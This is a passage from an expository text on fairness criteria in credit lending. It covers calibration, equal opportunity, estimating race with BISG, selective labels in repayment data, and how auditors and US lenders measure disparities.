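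A set of decisions can come from a calibrated score and a given cut-off if and only if, in each group, the approved applicants have a repayment rate no lower than the cut-off and the refused applicants have a rate below it. When this condition holds, the designer can give every approved applicant in a group the same score, equal to the overall repayment rate of that group's approved applicants, and score the refused applicants in the same way.

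The example just meets this condition. The policy with separate cut-offs approves 600 people in B, of whom 480, exactly 80%, would repay. So the designer can merge B's 90% and 60% bands and give all 600 people a score of 80%. B's other 400 applicants keep their score of 30%, and A's scores stay the same. The new score is calibrated in both groups. At a single cut-off of 80%, the lender approves the same people as before, and the true positive rate is 80% in both A and B.

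Even equalized odds is possible here, but the designer would have to raise A's false positive rate to 30% without changing its true positive rate. One way is to refuse 16 of the 640 people in A's 90% band at random and approve 36 of A's other 360 applicants at random. On average, the lender then approves 576 of A's would-be repayers and 84 of its would-be defaulters, so A has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, the same as B. The approved group repays at 87.3% and the refused group at 42.4%, so the condition for a calibrated score still holds.

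This doesn't contradict either theorem. B's approved applicants still have a lower repayment rate than A's, as Chouldechova's formula requires. The average scores of applicants who would repay are now further apart, at 81% in A and 70% in B. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar can also remove the error disparities in COMPAS, which Pleiss and colleagues could not, because they equalize error rates at one cut-off and let the average scores differ.

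They also tested the method on a simulated lending problem. Using more than 1,800 features from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a US household survey, they predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utilities two years later. The groups were people with and without education beyond secondary school, and the cut-off was about 90%. The most accurate score gave true positive rates of 79.5% for the more educated group and 66.1% for the other. Their method gave 72.7% for both, while the mean squared error of the scores rose only from 0.072 to 0.073. Removing sensitive features did much worse, with true positive rates of 60.3% and 51.8%.

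The method works only for a particular cut-off or a narrow range of cut-offs, and the range of possible solutions shrinks as defaults become very expensive. It usually has to randomize some scores. In the example, it also hides information that someone might need. Applicants in B who scored 90% now score 80%, and would pay more if the lender set interest rates by risk. A lender that could still see the original scores would know that 200 of the 600 loans lose money on average, and might refuse them.

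A lender could also merge scores to exclude B. It could give everyone in the group a score of 60%, which is calibrated, and approve none of them. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a more plausible version, in which a bank scores people only by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups. The bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy black applicants who live in high-risk areas. Calibration is compatible with equal opportunity partly because it puts few constraints on lending decisions.

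### What ordinary training produces

Ordinary training tends to favour calibration before a lender chooses between the criteria. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) show that a model trained only to predict accurately tends towards calibration within groups, even when calibration isn't required. The same training tends not to satisfy equalized odds.

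Their main bound compares a score with the best possible one, which uses all the lender's data as well as group membership. For squared error, let the excess loss be the amount by which the score's average squared error exceeds that of the best score. The calibration gap, the average distance between a score and the actual repayment rate for that score within the applicant's group, is then at most

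4 × √(excess loss)

An excess loss of 0.0001 limits the gap to four percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for a small minority. For a group that makes up a share q of applicants, the bound is 2 × √(excess loss / q), so the same excess loss allows a gap of nearly nine points when the group is 5% of applicants.

Excess loss can come from too few training examples, a model that is too simple, or data that leave out a relevant difference between groups. When the data leave out such a difference, applicants from two groups can have identical files but repay at different rates. A model that uses only those files will then be miscalibrated for at least one group, no matter how many examples it is trained on.

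There is also a minimum for the failure of equalized odds. Liu and colleagues define a separation gap as the average distance between the mean score for people with a given outcome in one group and the mean score for everyone with that outcome. For the best possible score, it is at least

(share of the variation in repayment that the data can't explain) × (average distance of the groups' base rates from the overall rate)

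In the example, the data leave 68% of the variation unexplained, and each group's base rate is six points from the overall rate of 66%. The minimum gap is therefore 4.1 points, the same as the actual gap. More training won't reduce the gap, though more informative data might.

Liu and colleagues observed both tendencies when they used data on 48,842 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A standard logistic regression was close to calibrated by sex and race, and only slightly less so without those characteristics. As they added training examples, the differences between groups in what a score meant shrank, but the separation gap did not. They conclude that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who would already trust unconstrained machine learning in that setting. A lender's score may therefore be calibrated because of competent modelling,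 without any particular effort to be fair.

### When the criteria hold only roughly

No real score is exactly calibrated, so a theorem about exact equality might seem to have little practical force. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore proved an approximate version. If all three of their conditions hold within a relative error of ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

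or the average score of would-be repayers is at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. For an error of 1%, f is 0.105. The example's base rates differ by 12 points, so a score that met the conditions this closely would have to give repayers an average of at least 89.5%. The actual averages are 81% and 72%. For an error of 5%, however, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules out anything in the example.

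*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a bound that grows in direct proportion to the errors and so remains useful over a wider range. For a calibrated score, it says that

(difference in base rates) × (average error in one group) ≤ p′ × (repayers' gap) + (1 − p′) × (defaulters' gap)

where p′ is the other group's base rate, each gap is the difference between the groups' average scores, and error is the distance between a score and the outcome, counted as 1 for repayment and 0 for default. The average error in B is 33.6 points. Multiplying it by the 12-point difference in base rates shows that the weighted gap must be at least four points. In fact it is 8.4 points, so the lender might be able to shrink the imbalance, but not remove it without better predictions. If the base rates had differed by only one point, the minimum would have been about a third of a point, which few people would worry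 about.

This may be why the conflict often looks milder in data than in theory. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites empirical work in which many models came close to satisfying the incompatible criteria when small differences were allowed. Whether a lender can find such a model depends on how far apart its groups' base rates are and how well it predicts.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) replaces the bounds with an exact equation. For any score that is calibrated overall, a weighted sum of miscalibration within groups and error imbalance between them equals a fixed total, which Elzayn and Goldin call the unfairness budget. The budget is the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the repayers and its share of the defaulters. In the example, the mean squared error is 0.152, and A supplies 54.5% of the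 repayers but 41.2% of the defaulters, so the budget is about 0.020. Since the scores are calibrated within groups, the whole budget is error imbalance.

At a given level of accuracy, a lender can reduce one kind of unfairness only by increasing the other. Better predictions reduce the total unfairness and worse ones increase it, so the harm from withholding information can be measured. For example, giving everyone in A a score of 72% raises the mean squared error to 0.185 and the total unfairness by about a fifth, and the whole increase is a larger imbalance among would-be defaulters. Elzayn and Goldin found in their experiments that many methods for making models fairer mostly moved unfairness from one criterion to another.

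All these results treat applicants' behaviour as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to obey a law after considering how the authorities will classify them. If the evidence about individuals has the same distribution in both groups, the rule that produces the most compliance also equalizes error rates. It needn't equalize PPVs, so the conflict in Chouldechova's formula remains. But the formula's base rates are no longer fixed, because the rule affects how many people comply.

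## Assembling the data for an audit

Every calculation so far has used each applicant's group and whether they would repay. An auditor in the United States usually has to estimate both, because most lenders are not allowed to ask about race and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The measured gap between groups depends heavily on the method of estimation. In the examples below, one method shrinks a 20-point gap to 3 points and another widens a 40-point gap to 100.

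### What a lender may ask

Regulation B, a rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer lending in the US, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions (*§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*). Mortgage lenders generally have to ask. Any lender may ask to test its own compliance, if it tells applicants that they needn't answer and that it can't lawfully discriminate based on what they say. From 1 January 2028, some lenders to small businesses will have to collect data, according to the law firm Cooley in *CFPB Finalizes Narrower Version of Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*. Age isn't on the list of forbidden questions, so an auditor can compare age bands using ordinary application records.

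Only some applicants answer a voluntary demographic question. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data to simulate audits with missing demographic labels. Each audit recommended one of several methods for reducing gaps between groups. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with every label and a new random seed changed it in 54%. This is only mildly reassuring, because Tomar measured the gaps using all the true labels, whereas an auditor of car loans, credit cards or personal loans normally has none.

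### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009. Coots and colleagues used it in their audit of the online lending platform. The CFPB described its own version in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). In outline, the auditor does the following:

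1. Tidy up the applicant's surname and look it up in a census list of 151,671 surnames, which covers about 90% of the population. The list gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic categories. For example, 73% of people called Smith are white.
2. Locate the applicant's address in a census block group, a small area, or in a ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
3. For each category, look up what share of the country's adults in that category live in that area.
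4. For each category, multiply the share from step 1 by the share from step 3. Then divide each product by the sum of all six.

The last step is Bayes' rule:

Pr(race | name, place) = Pr(race | name) × Pr(place | race) / (sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone called Smith who isn't white is black. One Smith lives in an area with 1 in 100,000 of the country's white adults and 6 in 100,000 of its black adults. The products are 0.73 × 1 = 0.73 for white and 0.27 × 6 = 1.62 for black, so the probability that this person is black is 1.62 / 2.35, or 69%, compared with 27% from the name alone. The rule assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

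The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. It first dropped 12% of the 216,798 applications, nearly all because the applicant's surname wasn't on the list. Among the rest, BISG separated black applicants from everyone else with an AUC of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. For American Indians, the AUC was only 0.68.

BISG's scores are probabilities for the general population, and they were miscalibrated for these mortgage applicants, who are a different mix of people. The scores implied that 7.5% of the applicants were black, but only 6.2% said they were. Among the 597 applicants with a 50% to 60% probability of being Hispanic, 47% said they were Hispanic.

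### From probabilities to a gap

The auditor could give each person a single label, for example by treating everyone with a probability of at least 80% as a member of the group. In the CFPB's data, that rule gives a count of 8,314 Hispanic applicants, 25% fewer than the 11,073 who reported being Hispanic. Adding up everyone's probabilities gives 11,516, 4% more than reported.

Wrong group labels also mix the groups together. Suppose an auditor of the running example knows who would repay, but puts a random 20% of each group's 1,000 applicants in the other group. The pool labelled A then has 576 would-be repayers from A and 120 from B. The lender approved about 533 of these 696 people, or 76.6%. In the pool labelled B, it approved about 403 of 624, or 64.6%. The measured gap in true positive rates is therefore about 12 points, when the true gap is 20. If the auditor mislabels the same share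 of two equal-sized pools at random, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2 × the share mislabelled), and a larger sample doesn't correct the error.

In practice, mislabelling is rarely random. The CFPB used BISG to support a $98 million fine against a car lender, and critics then found that the method seemed to overstate disparities. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this could happen. In one example, a high-income neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and a low-income neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the first neighbourhood and nobody in the second, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group. An auditor who labels people by their neighbourhood's majority finds rates of 100% and 0%, because the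 mislabelled people are those whose outcomes are unusual for their group.

Instead of assigning labels, the auditor can weight people by probability. Someone with a 70% chance of belonging to the advantaged group then counts as 0.7 of an applicant in that group and 0.3 in the other. The auditor can also use regression to find the pair of group approval rates that best explains how approvals vary with those probabilities. The table compares the three methods on the example above and on a variation in which the lender approves 80% of the advantaged group and 60% of the disadvantaged group wherever they live.

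| Gap in approval rates, in points | Approval depends only on neighbourhood | Approval depends only on group |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 20 |
| One label each | 100 | 8 |
| Weighting | 40 | 3.2 |
| Regression | 250 | 20 |

In the second case, the neighbourhoods have approval rates of 74% and 66%. Weighting averages these similar rates and hides most of the gap between the groups. Regression solves 0.7a + 0.3d = 74 and 0.3a + 0.7d = 66, where a and d are the two groups' approval rates, and gets exactly 80% and 60%. In the first case, the same method gives impossible rates of 175% and −75%. That error is obvious, but a weaker neighbourhood effect would produce one that looked plausible.

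Weighting is reliable if race is unrelated to approval among people with the same name and address, while regression is reliable if name and address are unrelated to approval among people of the same race. These assumptions are nearly opposite, and an auditor who can't see race can't check either directly. When Chen and colleagues estimated race from location in real mortgage data, single labels generally overstated the gap, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

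The latest work favours regression with carefully estimated race probabilities. Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, used 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area, with applicants' reported race and invented surnames. The true adverse impact ratio, which is the black approval rate divided by the white one, was 86.9%. Weighting with standard probabilities typically missed it by 10.6 points, while regression with probabilities adjusted for income missed it by 2.2. The area's population is 45% Hispanic, but only 17% of the applicants were, and adjusting for income lowered the starting estimate of the applicants' Hispanic share to 26%.

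This test favored regression because Fisher and colleagues drew surnames at random within each race, which guaranteed that surname had no effect of its own on approval. In a separate simulation, they gave one area's residents a different chance of approval from everyone else. Once that difference reached about 30 points, regression did worse than the simpler methods. Still, the usual bias in weighting matters because it makes lenders look fairer than they are. Fisher and colleagues cite a study of small-business loans by Greenwald and colleagues in which weighting with BISG found a gap of 1.4 points, compared with 2.3 when the race probabilities came from images.

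McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, relax the assumption about addresses by letting address affect the outcome. They assume only that surname doesn't affect it once race and address are fixed. In effect, the auditor compares people with different surnames in the same neighbourhood. On North Carolina voter records, their method reduced error by up to 84% in estimates of party registration by race.

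They also find that weighting works when the auditor has all the information that the decision-maker used and includes it in the race probabilities. An auditor of automated lending could obtain that information, because the software uses only recorded data, but census tables don't give the probability of race for every combination of income, debts and payment history. For weighting to give correct true positive rates, repayment would also have to be unrelated to race among people with the same data. Assuming this is close to assuming the calibration that an auditor may want to test.

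True positive rates add another difficulty because they cover only applicants who would repay. In the running example, group B makes up half the applicants but only 45% of the would-be repayers, so probabilities of group membership that are right for applicants are slightly wrong for repayers. The auditor could adjust them, but would first have to estimate who would repay.

### The missing repayments

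A lender sees repayment only for the loans it makes, a problem known as selective labels. This makes it useless to audit equal opportunity by comparing true positive rates among approved loans. Everyone in that calculation has been approved, so the rate is 100% by construction. In the example, it is 576 out of 576 in A and 360 out of 360 in B. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap measured this way is always zero, however the lender behaves.

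B's true positive rate depends heavily on how many of the 600 applicants refused in B would have repaid. The rate is 100% if none of them would have, and 360 / 960, or 37.5%, if all of them would have. For A, with 360 refused applicants, the range is 61.5% to 100%. The lender's own records are therefore consistent with a gap of 62.5 points in A's favour or 38.5 points in B's.

### Predicting what refused applicants would have done

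The cheapest remedy is to impute the missing outcomes by fitting a model of repayment to the approved loans and applying it to the other applicants. Lenders already do something similar when they build scores, as the FDIC's manual describes. Imputation assumes that refused applicants would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with the same recorded data.

A loan officer may break this assumption by refusing people for reasons not recorded in the file. Software can't do that, but if it applies a strict cut-off, no approved applicant resembles the people below the cut-off. In the example, everyone with a loan scored 90%, so the loans provide no evidence about people who scored 60% or 30%.

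The public records of LendingClub, an American online lender, show how large this gap can be. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 applications from 2012, of which 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. LendingClub required a credit score of at least 660 that year. None of the 180,903 applications with recorded scores below 660, 46% of the total, became a loan, nor did any of the 23,097 with no usable score. A model trained on these loans will still produce a repayment probability for someone with a score of 600, but only by extrapolating from borrowers who scored 660 or higher.

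Even above 660, the records for refused applicants and borrowers aren't directly comparable. Those for refused applicants give the amount they requested, whereas those for borrowers give the amount of the loan, which LendingClub sometimes set below the request. An imputation model could treat this difference in record-keeping as a difference in risk.

Mansouri compared three models for predicting loan default by the size of each model's errors in its worst 5% of cases. On issued loans alone, a model that gave extra weight to defaults did best. When Mansouri imputed outcomes for all applicants, two of the three pairwise rankings reversed. Mansouri also hid about 55% of the known outcomes of issued loans, in a way that depended on whether the borrower had repaid, to test whether the rankings could be recovered. Assuming that the hidden loans were similar to the visible ones gave a definite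 ranking in all 120 comparisons, but 16 of those rankings were wrong.

Errors in imputation feed straight into the true positive rate. Valdrighi and colleagues derive a formula for this:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r × e / s)

where r is the share of the group that the lender refused, e is how far the model overstates repayment among those people, and s is the group's estimated base rate. In B, 40% of refused applicants would repay. If the model predicts 50%, then e is 0.1, s is 0.66 and the measured rate is 54.5% instead of 60%. If it predicts only 15%, the measured rate is 80% and the gap with A vanishes. An auditor who imputes outcomes with the lender's own score should worry about this. If the score underrates B's refused applicants, the audit will too, and the lender will look fairer because its score is wrong.

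### Finding evidence about refused applicants

Many people whom one lender refuses borrow from another, and a credit bureau may have a record of whether they repaid. An auditor who uses those records assumes that the applicants who found a loan elsewhere resemble those who didn't, and that they would have repaid or defaulted on this lender's loan just as they did on the other. The first assumption is doubtful because other lenders also choose the better risks. Suppose they lend to all 200 people in B's 60% band and to a random 100 of the 400 in its 30% band. Half of these 300 borrowers repay. If the auditor applies that rate to all 600 refused applicants, the estimate of B's true positive rate is 54.5%, which overstates the gap by more than five percentage points.

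Differences in leniency between loan officers can provide better evidence. Suppose a bank assigns applications to its officers at random. A strict officer approves only B's 90% band, and a lenient one approves the 60% band too. Since both see the same mix of people, an auditor can use the lenient officer's loans in the 60% band to estimate how many of the applicants the strict officer refused in that band would have repaid. This assumes that assignment really is random and that the officer affects repayment only by approving or refusing. Neither officer approves the 30% band, so its repayment rate remains unknown, but the range for B's true positive rate under the strict rule narrows from 37.5–100% to 41–75%. For a fully automated lender, an auditor could use a change of cut-off in the same way, if the people who applied before and after it were alike.

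The most direct evidence comes from approving a random sample of the applicants a lender would normally refuse. If the lender approves a tenth of them, it makes 60 extra loans in B and should see about 24 repaid. Multiplying by ten gives the correct figure of 240 would-be repayers, subject to sampling error. The method needs few assumptions beyond the sample being truly random and people accepting the loans on the usual terms. But at a gain of 1 per repaid loan and a loss of 4 per default, the extra loans in both groups would cost 192, out of a normal profit of 520. A lender with a million applicants could learn as much by sampling a much smaller share of those it refuses. It could also sample more heavily near the cut-off and correct for this by weighting each result by the inverse of that person's chance of approval, provided every kind of refused applicant has some chance.

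Valdrighi and colleagues combine imputation with this kind of experiment. Their simulated lender has the same 80% break-even rate as the running example, and its applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. A borrower's score rises by one after repayment and falls by one after default. The lender learns by trial and error which applicants to approve, and predicts repayment for the rest. Training penalizes the lender when the measured gap is too large and when approved applicants differ too much from refused ones. The second penalty pushes the lender to approve some risky applicants, whose outcomes the prediction model can learn from.

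Methods that measured fairness only on approved loans left true gaps of 30 to 41 points, about the same as a lender trained purely for profit. The new method reduced the gap to between 3 and 5 points, as good as a version of an older method that was given everyone's true outcome. But the lender earned less with the new method, reaching a reported total of about 1,246 from a starting balance of 1,000, compared with 1,625 for the profit-seeking lender. The result also comes from a simple simulation, and Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning by making real decisions may not be feasible when the consequences for people are serious.

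### Reporting a range

An auditor who doesn't trust any of these estimates can report bounds instead. The widest bounds require no assumptions but may be almost uninformative, as the range for B shows. Mansouri narrows the bounds by limiting how far the hidden outcomes can differ from the visible ones. The auditor chooses a number Γ and assumes that the odds of default for hidden cases are within a factor of Γ of the odds for observed cases with the same data.

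The same idea works for the running example, with the model's scores as the reference. Suppose Γ is 2. A score of 60% means odds of 1.5, so the true odds could be anywhere from 0.75 to 3 and the true repayment rate from 43% to 75%. For a score of 30%, the true rate could be from 18% to 46%. A's true positive rate then lies between 74% and 86%, and B's between 52% and 70%. The gap could be as small as 4 points or as large as 34, so an auditor could defend the conclusion that A's rate is higher without claiming that the gap is 20 points.

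The weakness is that the lender's records can't show which value of Γ to choose. But the assumption is explicit, so a critic who thinks the scores could be wrong by a factor of 3 can redo the calculation. In Mansouri's test with hidden loans, allowing for the right amount of difference settled 37 of 60 comparisons, all correctly, and left the other 23 undecided.

### What counts as repayment

Even with complete records, the auditor has to decide who counts as a repayer. If 55% of defaulters eventually pay everything, as Kozodoi and colleagues assumed, and the auditor counts them as repayers, A's true positive rate falls from 80% to 70% and B's from 60% to 47%. The gap grows to 23 points, although the lender's decisions have not changed, because the lender refused most of the people who now count as repayers. The auditor should also use outcomes for the loan under audit. In Hardt and colleagues'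 data, default on any debt was far more common than default on a particular new loan, so bureau records of any default would greatly overstate the risk on the new loan.

The time window raises a similar problem. If it is short, the auditor counts people who default later as repayers. If it is long, the auditor is judging decisions from years ago, perhaps made by a model the lender has since replaced. Dropping the unfinished loans from a recent sample doesn't help, because it leaves mainly people who paid off early or defaulted early. Mansouri could drop unfinished loans fairly safely because the 2012 loans had at least five years to finish.

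Prices are harder to deal with because they can change whether an applicant would repay. Suppose the lender rejects everyone in B's 60% band, but would have charged them so much interest that only 40% of them would repay. B now has 560 would-be repayers instead of 600, so its true positive rate rises from 60% to 64%. This narrows the gap, although the lender approves no one new.

Mansouri defines the outcome under one specified action that is the same for everyone. An auditor could do this by fixing the amount, the term and the interest rate, and asking who would repay that loan. But then some outcomes are missing even for approved applicants, because a borrower who defaulted at 25% interest might have repaid at 15%. To estimate how many such borrowers would have repaid, the auditor needs data from a lender that has varied its interest rates at random, or nearly so, among similar borrowers.

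## Measuring the gap, and what lenders test in practice

An auditor who knows or has estimated each applicant's group and outcome can measure equal opportunity with simple arithmetic. The US lenders whose practices researchers have documented mostly compare approval rates instead, which doesn't require repayment data but can give a different result for the same lender.

### The calculation

The auditor works in this order:

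1. Fix the decision rule. This includes the version of the model, the cut-off and any manual overrides, because all of them affect who gets a loan.
2. Fix the population, normally everyone who applied for one product in a given period.
3. Work out each group's true positive rate. In the running example, this is 576 / 720 = 80% for A and 360 / 600 = 60% for B.
4. Take the difference, 20 points, and the ratio, 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.
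5. Add a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance.

The second step can remove a lot of data. *Auditing Discriminatory Patterns in Mortgage Lending Through Association Rules and Fair Binning* (Rathod, Chande and Nagda, 2026) started with 204,100 Chicago records that lenders had filed under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and kept only loans made and applications refused, which removed a third of the records. For equal opportunity, an applicant who was approved but declined the loan should still count as approved.

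For the fifth step, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 720 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.025

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.9 points, so the gap is between about 15 and 25 points. The corresponding range for the ratio is 0.70 to 0.81.

This margin allows only for chance variation in who applied, and assumes the auditor knows which applicants would have repaid. If the lender had to find out by approving a random tenth of the applicants it normally refuses, the margin would roughly double, to 10.5 points.

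Even with complete records, the margin of error is wider for the gap in true positive rates than for the gap in approval rates, which is 24 points, plus or minus 4.3. This is because true positive rates use only the 1,320 applicants who would repay, rather than all 2,000. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes the same problem for an auditor who queries a model one case at a time. Equal opportunity was substantially harder to audit than approval rates because fewer cases were usable.

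The auditor should report both the difference and the ratio. Suppose the lender ran short of money and approved a random tenth of the applicants in each group's 90% band. The true positive rates would fall to 8% and 6%, a difference of only 2 points, but the ratio would still be 0.75.

The choice matters in real data too. Rathod and colleagues sorted their applicants into clusters with similar incomes, loan sizes, debts and loan-to-value ratios, then flagged any cluster where a group's approval rate was less than 0.8 times the reference group's. In the most indebted cluster, lenders refused 84.9% of black applicants and 76.8% of white applicants. The gap is only 8 points, but the ratio of approval rates is 0.65, so the audit flagged it. In a better-off cluster, lenders refused 25% of black applicants and 9% of white applicants, a gap of 16 points, which escaped a flag because the ratio was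 0.82. (The records contain no credit scores or repayments, so none of these figures is a true positive rate.)

### Other cut-offs and smaller groups

The size of the gap depends on the cut-off. In the example, the gap is 20 points at a cut-off of 90%, 10 points at 60%, and zero at 30%, where the lender approves everyone. An auditor who tested 60% when the lender used 90% would report half the actual gap. It makes sense to report the gap at the cut-off in use and at any others the lender might plausibly adopt.

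An average can also hide differences within a group. Suppose half of B's 600 would-be repayers are women, and the lender approves 150 of the women and 210 of the men. B's rate is still 60%, but the gap with A is 30 points for B's women and 10 for its men.

Smaller groups often have too little data for a reliable estimate. If only 10 of B's would-be repayers were over 62 and the lender approved 6 of them, their rate would also be 60%, but it would be nearly useless as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary formula only when each group has at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals. For smaller groups, it starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, then updates on the data. For these 10 people, that method gives a range for the gap from a few points in their favour to almost 50 points against them.

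Ferrara and colleagues also work out when a group is too small for an audit of approval rates to detect a disadvantage. If a lender refuses 30% of people overall, the audit can detect a disadvantage in a group of 10 only if at least 6 are refused. If the lender refuses 90% overall, the group must have at least 35 members, even if every one of them is refused. An auditor who checks many groups also risks false alarms, because when no gap exists, about one in twenty tests at the 5% level will still find one.

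Pass marks add another source of error. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reran models with different numerical precision and checked whether the verdicts changed, using a gap of five points as the pass mark. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval included five points, and in none of the 43 where it didn't. An auditor who reports the interval therefore shows readers which verdicts are at risk of changing.

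### Testing for a gap and tracing it to a variable

Hurlin and colleagues replace the pass mark with a statistical test of whether the gap could be zero. For equal opportunity, the test uses only would-be repayers. The lender in the example approves 936 of the 1,320, or 70.9%. If approval had nothing to do with group, it would approve about 510.5 people in A and 425.5 in B, whereas it actually approves 576 and 360. The auditor does the same for refusals, then adds up

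(actual count − expected count)² / expected count

over all four counts. The total is 63.5. If the true rates were equal, chance alone would produce a total above 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so the test rejects equal opportunity. The same formula can test the other criteria, with different groups of applicants and different outcomes in the cells.

Hurlin and colleagues tried this on 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women. They trained six kinds of model, first with the borrower's sex as an input and then without it. One of the six failed the equal opportunity test when sex was included, and none failed when it was left out. They then retrained one of the models, a decision tree, after changing the range of settings that the training procedure could search, such as the tree's maximum depth. The p-value, the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal, fell from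 0.889 to 0.010. This routine technical choice turned a clear pass into a clear failure, although the new tree was also less accurate, with an AUC of 0.839 instead of 0.887.

Passing such a test is weak evidence of fairness, although Hurlin and colleagues describe the models that pass as fair. Only 201 women and 499 men in their data repaid, so if a model approved about 90% of them, a gap of up to 5 percentage points would normally pass. Hurlin and colleagues also tested the models on the same loans used to train them. Very large samples create the opposite problem, because even a small gap fails. If each group in the running example had a million applicants, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would fail.

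To find out which variables produce a gap, Hurlin and colleagues set one variable to the same value for every applicant, recalculate the decisions and repeat the test. They do this for each value the variable can take. If the gap stops being statistically significant at any value, the variable is a "candidate" cause. The retrained tree had six candidates, including credit history, savings and whether the borrower had a telephone. When everyone was treated as having no telephone, the difference in approval rates was no longer significant, and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

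The telephone result is surprising because having a telephone was only weakly related to sex or default, so a search for variables that correlate with sex might have missed it. But a candidate variable isn't necessarily a stand-in for sex. Any value that pushes nearly everyone over the cut-off will close the gap, whatever the variable means. In the German data, one value of account status made the tree approve everybody.

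Hurlin and colleagues repeated the exercise on Taiwanese credit card data, this time testing the models on 8,575 customers held out of training. One model, built from many small decision trees, failed equal opportunity between men and women. Holding the previous payment amount constant removed the model's significant difference in approval rates, again with little loss of accuracy.

### When default is the positive outcome

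An auditor who codes default as 1 can do everything else correctly and still measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) analysed 1,344,936 finished LendingClub loans and used equal opportunity as its main test. The model caught 72.8% of defaulters with incomes below $50,000, but only 56.0% of those with incomes above $100,000. The paper presents the 16.9-point difference as an equal opportunity gap.

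With repayment as the positive outcome, the gap is in false positive rates. The model would approve 27.2% of low-income defaulters and 44.0% of high-income ones. This doesn't show whether poorer people who would repay are less likely to get a loan.

The study still helps explain the gap. Removing income from the model cut the gap to 7.5 points, and removing the interest rate as well cut it to 3.6. LendingClub had charged high-income defaulters slightly lower rates, so a model without income data could still partly infer income from the interest rate.

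### What lenders measure

The best account of what lenders do comes from Black and colleagues, who interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a lender subject to fair lending law described a team responsible for complying with it. Typically, the team first ranks models by risk, and those that approve or price loans rank highest. It then reviews the inputs, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists, and bans those that are too closely related to a protected characteristic. The riskiest models are also tested for disparities in outcomes.

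For that test, participants named three main measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. In the example, it is 40% / 64% = 0.625.
- The standardized mean difference is the difference between two groups' average outcomes, divided by the standard deviation across all applicants. It suits scores and interest rates. The example's average scores are 72% and 60% and the standard deviation is 26.8 points, so the result is 0.45.
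- The marginal effect is usually the difference in approval rates in percentage points, here 24.

None of them uses repayment. At one institution, the team also compares each group's predicted default rate with its historical rate, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the disparity worse. The example's lender would pass because its scores correctly predict the groups' default rates of 28% and 40%, even though their true positive rates are 20 points apart.

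According to the participants, regulators have never set a metric or a threshold. One engineer had hardly seen two institutions test for bias the same way. Some firms used this freedom to try better methods, and others used it to do the minimum. One lawyer's firm often didn't test ordinary models because it was confident it could justify them. Most testing covered only race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too. The interviews may make the industry look better than it is, since participants had reasons to present their work well, and Black and colleagues didn't speak to anyone from smaller lenders.

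Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) shows thresholds in use. Upstart runs an online lending platform whose machine learning model uses data on borrowers' education, among other things. After civil rights and borrowers' groups raised concerns, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor the model. The firm investigated further if a disparity was statistically significant and either the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90 or, for interest rates, the standardized mean difference was above 0.30. The 0.90 cutoff is stricter than the better-known four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. Black, Hispanic and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only black applicants had a ratio below 0.90.

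Relman Colfax deliberately did not adjust for creditworthiness at this stage. Even if every input is legitimate, another model might perform as well with a smaller disparity, so a large gap in approval rates is a reason to look for one. The adverse impact ratio is useful for deciding when to investigate further, but it is a poor substitute for a true positive rate, as the next table shows.

| Lending policy | Adverse impact ratio | True positive rate gap |
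|---|---|---|
| 90% cut-off for both groups | 0.625 | 20 points |
| 60% cut-off for both groups | 0.789 | 10 points |
| 90% cut-off for A, 60% for B | 0.938 | 0 |
| Perfect prediction in both groups | 0.833 | 0 |
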